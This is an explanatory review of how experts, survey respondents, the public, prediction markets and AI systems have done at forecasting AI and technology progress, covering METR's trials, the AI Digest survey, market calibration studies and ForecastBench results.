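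*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described very fast AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, compared actual progress with the scenario for each measurable prediction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they found that progress had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July put the average at about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes a little over 18 months.

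The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category first gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. Todd points out that the scenario described the most likely course of events. If an event could be delayed by decades but can't come much sooner, its most likely year is earlier than its median year, so a scenario of this kind should turn out too fast more often than not.

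### The METR trial

The clearest case of experts overestimating AI comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that 16 developers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each on software projects they knew well. They forecast how long the tasks would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

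The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The 19% slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%, and applies to 16 experienced developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of those developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI reduced the time the original developers took by 18% and the time the new ones took by 4%, though both estimates are compatible with no effect.

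The second trial probably understates how much AI speeds developers up. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Becker and colleagues consider the results only very weak evidence of how much faster the developers had become.

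METR has since changed its method. In a pilot, it gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned each person an older or a newer AI model to help. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since both groups had AI, this doesn't show how much either gained compared with working without it.

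METR also spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

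The experts of early 2025 therefore got even the direction of the trial's effect wrong. Their forecasts would probably have been much closer if they had been predicting what AI would do for programmers by late 2026. Like the company leaders, they described an effect as present when it was still about a year away.

### Two forecasts about AI and biology

In biology, forecasters have predicted AI progress much too late on one question and much too early on another. In a survey on the first question, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's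 o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Individual expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

The second study was about practical work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A random half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast the share who would complete all three:

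| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages represent five successful novices without AI and four with it, so the trial can't show whether AI slightly helped or hurt. It does rule out a success rate with AI close to the 27% that the median forecaster expected. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, which would also explain why they expected 30% to succeed without AI. The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists and 30 people in each of the other groups.

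The two biology studies and the METR trial are some evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical use. The pattern is probably partly real, because an AI model that can explain a lab procedure can't physically carry it out, and the tests leave out much of what makes a job slow. But it isn't reliable, since forecasters also underestimated revenue and the share of work done with AI help, both of which measure use outside tests.

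### Why the forecasts missed

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that he expected progress to slow towards its earlier rate. AI had improved faster since 2024, but in early 2025 no one knew whether this would last, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Suppose a measure used to double every eight months and has recently doubled every four. Over the next 16 months, the old trend multiplies it by 4 and the new one by 16. An unsure forecaster might say 8. If the new trend holds, that forecast is half the true figure, though it was reasonable when it was made. Todd's explanation fits the misses on benchmarks and revenue quite well. It also means they shouldn't count as many separate failures, because most of them came from the same uncertain judgement about the trend.

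The second reason is thinking in straight lines. As Todd puts it, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%. A common way to straighten such a curve is to use the odds of solving a problem instead of the percentage. If a score has gone from 2% to 10% in two years, the odds have grown from 1/49 to 1/9, or about 5.4 times. The two methods then give very different forecasts:

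| | Now | In two years | In four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same number of points added | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| Same growth in the odds | 10% | 38% | 77% |

Someone who extrapolates in a straight line would be far off on the second row. This may have happened with FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, though Todd can only speak for his own reasoning. Straight-line extrapolation can't explain the error about the Olympiad, which was a single event with no score to extrapolate. The S-curve doesn't explain the hydrogen error either, because forecasters expected costs to fall faster than they did.

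Some forecasters also had an outdated view of what AI could do. When most of a group says "after 2030" and the event happens within months, the group has probably misjudged AI's existing abilities as well as how fast they would improve. Few virologists had reason to follow each new model, and the same may be true of the many ESPAI respondents who work on narrow technical problems. An organiser could test this by asking participants for the current best score before asking for a forecast. If those who know the score forecast much better, telling everyone the score would partly fix the problem.

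Giving forecasters a baseline is only a partial remedy, because the baseline can quickly go out of date. The time horizon that LEAP gave its panellists was accurate when the survey opened, but METR's published figure had doubled less than three weeks later.

Superforecasters may also have been misled by their method, which relies heavily on how often similar things have happened before. In politics this usually favours forecasts of little change. This habit served them well on carbon capture and in the laboratory trial, where they were closer than the experts, but badly on the AI benchmarks of 2022. The habit doesn't seem to be permanent, since by spring 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

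## How forecasts by audiences and the general public turned out

Newsletter readers choose whether to answer a poll, so the results are a poor guide to what anyone else believes. But if the questions have clear answers and a deadline, the poll can show how well its respondents forecast. In late 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to analyse the results.

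### The AI Digest survey

Most of the respondents came from AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Of all respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four out of five of those had five years or less. Respondents expected much faster progress than published researchers did. Half expected HLMI by 2030, whereas ESPAI's 2023 forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

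If people like these exaggerate the pace of AI, their one-year forecasts should have been too high. Here is how the median forecasts turned out:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
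| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(The second figures for SWE-bench and FrontierMath are for o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.)

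Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. All five were closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been, even one that started from o3's scores. On Cybench, some respondents had expected AI companies to keep quiet about good results, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench, some expected scores to rise sharply towards the maximum. Epoch AI found that the models it had run solved only 87% of the SWE-bench problems between them, so one model would have had to beat all of them combined to reach the median forecast of 88%.

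The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median of forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The near-perfect 40% came from combining the two groups. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI, while Epoch AI, which decided the outcome, never measured more than about 19% for o3.

Some of the other outcomes are also somewhat uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may not have been tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

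### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had a mixed record on everything else. Their two clear failures outside benchmarks were underestimating revenue by almost half and expecting more than three times as much public concern as there was. These errors went in opposite directions, so the respondents don't seem to have been simply too excited about AI or too sceptical of it.

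One reason for the difference is that people had more to go on for benchmarks, where companies publish new scores with every model. Another is that a percentage can't go above 100. Anyone who knew that o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench, and expected no decline, could have been wrong by at most 19 points. Revenue has no such ceiling. (Even a ceiling doesn't help people who ignore it: some respondents gave RE-Bench forecasts above 1.82, which is roughly the highest score the test allows.)

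The question about public concern used a poll in which people name the country's most important problem, so many people could worry about AI without naming it. In a poll of 1,000 people, the rise from 0.4% to 0.6% is only two more people, while a rise to the forecast 2% would have been 16 more. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a small round number, which seems likely. But a few expected more than 5%, some because they thought AI would cause visible job losses during 2025.

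The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its own models in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three levels. It removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that question. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

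The question on biological and similar risks depended on OpenAI's assessment of its models, which respondents misjudged. Epoch AI attributes the error to respondents underestimating how much AI could help people without expert training, but their doubts may have been reasonable. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices who had AI models from mid-2025 did no better than those who didn't.

### The outdated revenue figure

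The revenue question gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Suppose that everyone multiplied the figure in the question by the growth they expected. The median forecast then implies growth of 16/4.7, or 3.4 times, and the whole error splits into two factors:

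30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4), or 1.9 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The median forecast was too low partly because its baseline was outdated and partly because revenue grew by a factor of 4.75 rather than the expected 3.4. These two factors are almost equal in size, so the baseline may account for nearly half of the miss. With the correct baseline and the same expected growth, the median would have been about $22 billion, still much too low.

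Respondents may also have misread the question. It asked for annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue times 12, which for a fast-growing company is much more than it earned over the year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion. She at first thought she had forecast the full year's revenue by mistake, because the companies' total for 2025 was very close to that figure. She then realised she must have multiplied the supplied baseline, which was itself annualised. Both mistakes lead to nearly the same answer, so the forecasts alone don't show which one respondents made. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the full year's, which slightly favours the baseline explanation.

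Cotra concluded that her 2025 forecasts were, overall, somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. For the end of 2026, she forecast about 80% on FrontierMath and $110 billion in revenue for the same three companies. By Todd's figures, her benchmark forecast was too low this time, the reverse of her 2025 error. Her revenue forecast will probably prove too low as well, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at $100 billion by July, though that is well within her range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

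### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. They scored an average of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

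Three things make this result less surprising. The median forecasts were too low on some benchmarks and too high on others, so bullish forecasters did better on Cybench and worse on SWE-bench. Someone can also expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think HLMI is decades away, because they believe benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as someone with longer timelines who disagrees about how much benchmarks mean. And the two groups' timelines weren't very far apart, since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040.

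AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which "would naively indicate" that AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. This inference is weak because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, and the same argument would support their dates too.

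Among the organisers' staff who let the site show their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. Colleagues who did badly could have stayed anonymous, so these three results may overstate how well the staff did as a group. Kokotajlo answered before o3 came out, when forecasting was harder, and ranked 8th among the 138 people who did so.

### Ranges that can't all be right

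AI Digest let respondents add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between a third and two fifths of respondents gave a valid one. About 77% of all 906 intervals contained the true figure, close to the target of 80%. The share was only 58% for revenue and ranged from 70% to 87% for the other six quantities. The respondents who gave intervals don't look badly overconfident, but all the intervals on a question share one outcome, so this tests them on only seven outcomes.

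In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked visitors to his personal website roughly 30 questions whose answers would be known in 2027 and 2030. For half of the questions, readers had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) published the distribution of responses a few months later, long before anyone could grade them.

One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini found that no possible result would fall within more than half of the readers' ranges. For example, if ten readers were each 90% sure of their range, and five answered "20% to 40%" while the other five answered "60% to 90%", at most five could be right. A result of 30% would make the first five right, 75% would make the other five right, and 50% would make everyone wrong.

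A single question like this could be a fluke, since even a well-calibrated group will sometimes be badly wrong together. But when this happens on many questions, it limits the group's overall coverage. If at most half of the ranges can be right on half of the questions, overall coverage can't exceed 75%, even if every range on the others is right. Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across the questions, and that anyone could have avoided overconfidence on the contest question by answering "0 to 100".

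This method is useful because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes, but it can only detect overconfidence when people disagree. If all ten readers had answered "20% to 40%", their ranges would overlap perfectly and could still all be wrong. The method also doesn't show which readers are overconfident. One of them put the value of the leading AI company between $2 billion and $20 trillion, a range too wide to suggest overconfidence.

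Some readers gave ranges for the programming contest that ended below the halfway point. They were probably wrong on the day they answered, because Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 could already have beaten half of the field in some contests. By the time he published the answers, o3 ranked in the top 1% of people on Codeforces, a programming competition site. He points out that someone who last tried an AI model in early 2023 would have had good reason to think it was bad at programming.

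It isn't clear why Carlini's readers did so much worse with ranges than AI Digest's respondents. AI Digest asked about a date only a year away and supplied current figures, which makes it easier to choose a sensible width. Its ranges were also optional, so people uncomfortable with giving them could skip them.

### A conference poll

Conference audiences rarely answer anything that can be checked later. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit, held in San Francisco in November 2025, is a partial exception. More than 300 people answered an anonymous survey before the event, most of them founders of AI companies, followed by investors. Heath (2025), in *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race*, lists the results. Three of the seven questions asked for opinions or preferences, such as which venture capital firm's investments the respondent envied most. The other four were forecasts:

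| Question | Audience's answer | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $30 billion (median) | Almost certainly too low |
| Nvidia's value at the end of 2026 | $6 trillion (median) | Open until 31 December |
| Company at the top of LMArena's web development ranking at the end of 2026 | OpenAI (most votes) | Open until 31 December |
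| Year in which an expert committee declares that AGI exists | 2030 (most common answer) | Open |

The verdict on the revenue forecast follows from Todd's figures, which put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $100 billion in July and Anthropic's alone at about $65 billion in September. If Anthropic's revenue didn't fall over the summer, it was at most about $65 billion in July, so OpenAI's was at least about $35 billion.

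It is not entirely clear whether the audience thought it was forecasting OpenAI's total revenue for 2026 or its annualised revenue at the end of that year. Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025), who work for the newsletter that organised the summit, describe the question as being about the total in *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears*. The distinction makes little difference. If annualised revenue rose steadily from $20 billion to $35 billion by the end of July and then stopped growing, the year's total would still be about $31 billion.

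The audience had money in the industry and strong reasons to promote it, but expected OpenAI to grow by only half in a year. Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI* describes the audience as normally bullish but more restrained when anonymous. The anonymous answers may also have been more honest, but on this question they were less accurate than the boosters' forecasts.

The respondents also named Anthropic as the private company they would most like to invest in, ahead of OpenAI. By revenue that was a good choice, since Anthropic has grown far faster than most people expected. But it can't be scored as a forecast, because a good investment also depends on the price, and nobody stated one. The AGI answer of 2030 is partly a guess about how a contract would be applied, because when Heath wrote, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had said who would sit on the committee or how it would decide.

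### The general public

Members of the public have done much worse than specialists on the few forecasts that allow a direct comparison. Bridget Williams and the XPT's organisers describe a survey the organisers ran alongside the tournament, which put some of its questions to a sample of college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. On the questions that have resolved, the graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That would place them about third from the bottom among 100 participants. The gap is ten times the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament.

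Knowledge and talent explain only part of this gap. Tournament participants had months to work on their forecasts, teammates to argue with and rewards for accuracy, while the graduates filled in a survey. A fairer test would give both groups the same time and incentives. The survey sample also wasn't typical of the public, since everyone in it had a degree.

Combining the public's forecasts makes them more accurate. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a test in which expert forecasters, members of the public and AI models all answered the same 200 questions. The public's median forecast initially ranked second but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It dropped because AI models improved, not because the public's answers got worse. The test covers many subjects, so even the original second place is weak evidence of how well the public forecasts technology.

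The public mostly expects slower AI progress than experts do. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the public's average rating for AI's impact by 2040 was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's rating had barely risen from 7.18 nine months earlier. AI had already passed the public's end-of-2026 forecast for METR's software tasks before the survey closed.

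The public's median forecast of 2037 for eight-hour tasks can't be scored yet, but it looks much too late. If the record reaches six hours by the end of 2026, as Todd expects, progress would then have to nearly stop for 2037 to be right.

Karger and colleagues asked 401 members of the public, along with economists, AI specialists and highly accurate forecasters, how fast the American economy would grow with AI. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, somewhat above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. None of the groups' forecasts has resolved yet.

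## How prediction platforms and markets have done on technology

A prediction platform keeps a question open for weeks or years and lets anyone answer it and change their answer when news arrives, whereas a survey collects each respondent's answer once. Metaculus users give probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Polymarket and Kalshi users bet real money, and Manifold users bet play money.

Platforms also give their users feedback. Someone who keeps giving 90% to things that don't happen will lose points or money, whereas a survey respondent who does the same may never find out. All dated forecasts, including misses, stay on the site, so outsiders can calculate a track record. The drawback of open entry is that users pick their own questions, so some questions get few forecasters. An election can attract thousands, but the Metaculus question on when AI would solve a Millennium Prize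 Problem had 17.

### From many answers to one number

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's standard method sorts users' latest answers from oldest to newest. The nth answer gets a weight proportional to e^√n, and the site shows the weighted median. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 answers have about half of the total weight. The forecast can therefore reflect news before inactive users return, but a dozen people who believe the same rumour can also move it a long way.

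A market doesn't need a formula of this kind. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 70 cents, someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and someone who thinks it has a 60% chance expects to gain 10 cents by betting against it. Their trades push the price up or down until the two sides balance, so people read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance.

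Prediction market prices represent traders' beliefs only under certain conditions. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) derives these conditions for contracts on whether a company's earnings will beat analysts' forecasts. A price can mislead if the best-informed people have little money to bet, or if some traders buy contracts as insurance against an event they fear.

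A market price can be accurate even if most traders are not good forecasters. A study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts by researchers at London Business School and Yale classed only 3.14% of users as skilled winners, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*. These users and the market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, together took more than 30% of the profits. The researchers attribute the site's accuracy to this informed minority. If they are right, the accuracy of a market on a technical subject may depend on whether a few people who know the subject trade in it.

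### Thin trading and long horizons

Trading is very uneven across markets. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars, with $3.8 billion of trading in total. The average was about $1.3 million per market, but the median was $82,000.

In a market with few traders, the displayed price may be out of date or may reflect one person's bet. If the best offer to buy is 20 cents and the best offer to sell is 40 cents, a last trade at 38 cents doesn't show that anyone still thinks the chance is 38%. An automated market maker avoids this gap by always quoting a price at which it will trade. In a common version, the cost of raising the price from p to q is:

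cost = b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The operator chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b at $100, raising the price from 50% to 70% costs $51. The trader makes a $34 profit if the event happens and loses the $51 if it doesn't. Those amounts are $100 times the change in log score from replacing a 50% forecast with a 70% one, so the market pays people for improving on the previous forecast. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that markets of this type were more accurate than markets that match buyers with sellers, especially on questions with little activity.

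Decker found no systematic tendency for prediction markets with more trading to be more accurate, but this comparison is hard to interpret because people may bet more on events that are harder to predict. He therefore studied money that entered markets for reasons unrelated to the events being predicted. People who win a bet on Polymarket spend much of the money on the sorts of markets they already use, so a surprising election result can bring extra money into weather markets, for example. This extra money didn't change prices or accuracy in the short run. Decker acknowledges that people may still prepare better forecasts for markets they expect to be large.

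Long horizons cause a different problem, because a bet ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within two years, and traders can earn 4% a year on savings. A contract that pays $1 in two years if the event hasn't happened is worth $0.98/1.04², or about 91 cents, to someone who knows the odds. That person has no reason to bet for or against the event while its price is between about 2 and 9 cents, so the price can stay anywhere in that range. For a contract that ends in a month, with the same 2% chance, the upper limit is only 2.3 cents. Platforms can reduce this distortion by paying interest on the money in open bets.

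Prices in long-range markets on unlikely breakthroughs may therefore be too high even when traders know they are. Metaculus doesn't have this problem because its users don't stake money, but they may wait years for a score, which weakens their incentive to update their forecasts.

### The study of a million forecasts

In October 2026, the journal *PNAS* published the largest test of these platforms so far, by a group led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University. The group analysed 1,014,122 resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The data cover ten years and 12 subject areas, with forecasts made from a few hours to several years ahead.

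*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the study's main finding that the platforms were well calibrated overall. This held across all the platforms and in many subject areas, an impressive result for sites that let almost anyone take part.

NEWSru.co.il reports that calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Forecasts then became more accurate mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. *The knowability of the future*, the paper's preprint, presents the early calibration as a sign that people can know the future, in a statistical sense, earlier than is often assumed. That seems a little strong, because a quarter of the way through a one-day contract is only six hours in. Decker's criticism of judging markets by calibration alone applies here too, although the study also looked at accuracy.

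Good average calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. The platforms gave too much probability to events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too little to events connected with elections. NEWSru.co.il doesn't give the size of the technology bias, which could be small. If the data included 50,000 independent technology contracts with an average price of 30%, the standard error of the share that resolved yes would be about 0.2 percentage points, so the researchers could easily detect a bias of one point. Few decisions would change if a chance were 29% instead of 30%, but a bias of ten points would matter a great deal.

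Real contracts aren't independent, either. A site may offer ten contracts on ten possible levels of the same share price, so a million contracts provide much less evidence than a million separate events would.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which used data from Kalshi and Polymarket, also found that calibration varied with the subject, as well as with the time left and the size of the trades. Political prices tended to be too close to 50%, which makes them too low for favourites and too high for outsiders. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined about 2,500 markets and found that Polymarket was the least accurate platform and Kalshi the second least accurate. Their verdict was less favourable than that of Gilead's group.

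Markets on infectious disease may be a better guide than election markets to how markets handle technical subjects. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, point out that traders are self-selected and usually lack training in epidemiology. As the title indicates, the markets they studied did worse than simple statistical forecasts. Markets on AI research might have the same problem, although many people who bet on AI work with it.

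### Why platforms and panels seem to disagree

It could be true both that platforms overestimated technology events and that the XPT and LEAP panels mostly underestimated progress in AI, because the two findings cover different questions, periods and technologies.

Panels often forecast how high a score will go, while most contracts ask whether something will happen by a deadline. The same people can make opposite errors on these two kinds of question. Suppose forecasters predict a median year-end score of 40% on each of ten AI benchmarks, and give each score a 10% chance of passing 90%. If all ten scores end the year at 60%, every median forecast was too low. But if a platform had asked only whether each score would pass 90%, the 10% forecasts would look too high, because none did. Question writers tend to like dramatic thresholds, so this may well happen on real platforms.

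The form of the question can't explain every error, though, and in two cases the technology seems to have mattered more. The XPT's forecasters gave far too low a probability to AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which was a yes-or-no question with a deadline. They expected too much progress on the cost of green hydrogen, which was a question about a quantity.

The difference in time period probably matters less. Gilead's data go back ten years, but Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold have all opened since 2020, so much of the data must overlap with the years the panels were forecasting. A ten-year average could still hide a change after 2024, when AI progress sped up. Splitting the technology contracts by year would show whether the bias shrank or reversed.

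The mix of technologies alone could produce the whole disagreement. A site's technology section can include rocket launches, phone releases and company announcements as well as AI research. Suppose it has 900 contracts on other technologies and 100 on AI milestones, all priced at 30%. If 24% of the other events and 50% of the AI milestones happen, 26.6% of all the events happen. An analyst would correctly report that the site's technology prices were 3.4 percentage points too high overall, even though its AI prices were 20 points too low.

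Some AI contracts also give no information about the pace of progress. A market on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month has a separate contract for each company, and only one can pay out. If there are six contracts and their prices add up to 108%, the average price is 18%, but the average outcome is one in six, or 16.7%. The prices therefore look too optimistic about technology, even though the traders may have no view on whether AI is advancing quickly.

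The mix of technologies therefore seems the most likely explanation, and dramatic thresholds may be a second cause. Trading costs could also contribute, in which case the bias should be larger on long contracts than on short ones, and larger on real-money sites than on Metaculus. Anyone with the data behind the *PNAS* paper could test these explanations by separating AI from other technologies and comparing results by platform, year and question type.

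Metaculus's record on AI would be especially useful because many of its questions are about technical milestones. Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the site's combined forecasts as consistently better than an individual's. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the forecasts about AI are good, since a group's median can beat nearly all of its members even when they all expect slower progress than occurs. One of the site's most-cited questions, when AGI will arrive, can't be scored yet. Its forecasters' median date for the first Millennium Prize Problem is December 2035, which doesn't suggest excessive optimism about AI, though that question also requires the proof to appear in a journal.

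Platforms have overestimated technology in general, but for now that isn't a good reason to lower a 30% price on an AI milestone. Lowering the price might be right for a rocket launch, but the price on a mathematics benchmark might need to be raised.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete on the same kinds of questions as human forecasters. These questions cover many subjects, so the results are evidence about general forecasting skill and don't show how well these systems predict progress in AI.

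*ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and market questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, now ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often involve unusual events with little data.

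"Indistinguishable" here means that the institute's test did not detect a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, not that it showed them to be equally good. The p-value was 0.41, and researchers usually want one below 0.05 before they conclude that there is a difference. The data are therefore consistent with a small lead for either side.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected to how people present such results. The superforecasters answered once, in 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty, but Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that each adjustment adds uncertainty. The criticism is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned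 to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

Having more AI entries also makes it more likely that one will beat the superforecasters by luck. If 20 systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters and their scores varied independently, at least one would almost certainly rank above them. In practice the systems make similar errors, which reduces this effect, but the top entry's rank still overstates its skill.

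Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions are really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also says AI systems might be doing well by copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it had seen.

*The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark (84%) scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they had seen, and that none was demonstrably better.

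At least one AI system seems to add information to the market consensus. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets. The average of its forecasts and the consensus was more accurate than the consensus alone. Copying the market price couldn't have produced that improvement, so the system must have found some information that traders had missed or underused.

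Metaculus's contests avoid the problem of the old baseline because its professional forecasters and the AI bots answer the same new questions. The bots have caught up quickly. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. The gap was even smaller in summer 2026, when the two groups nearly tied.

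Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot that summer. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best bots, finishing about 12 points behind the professionals.

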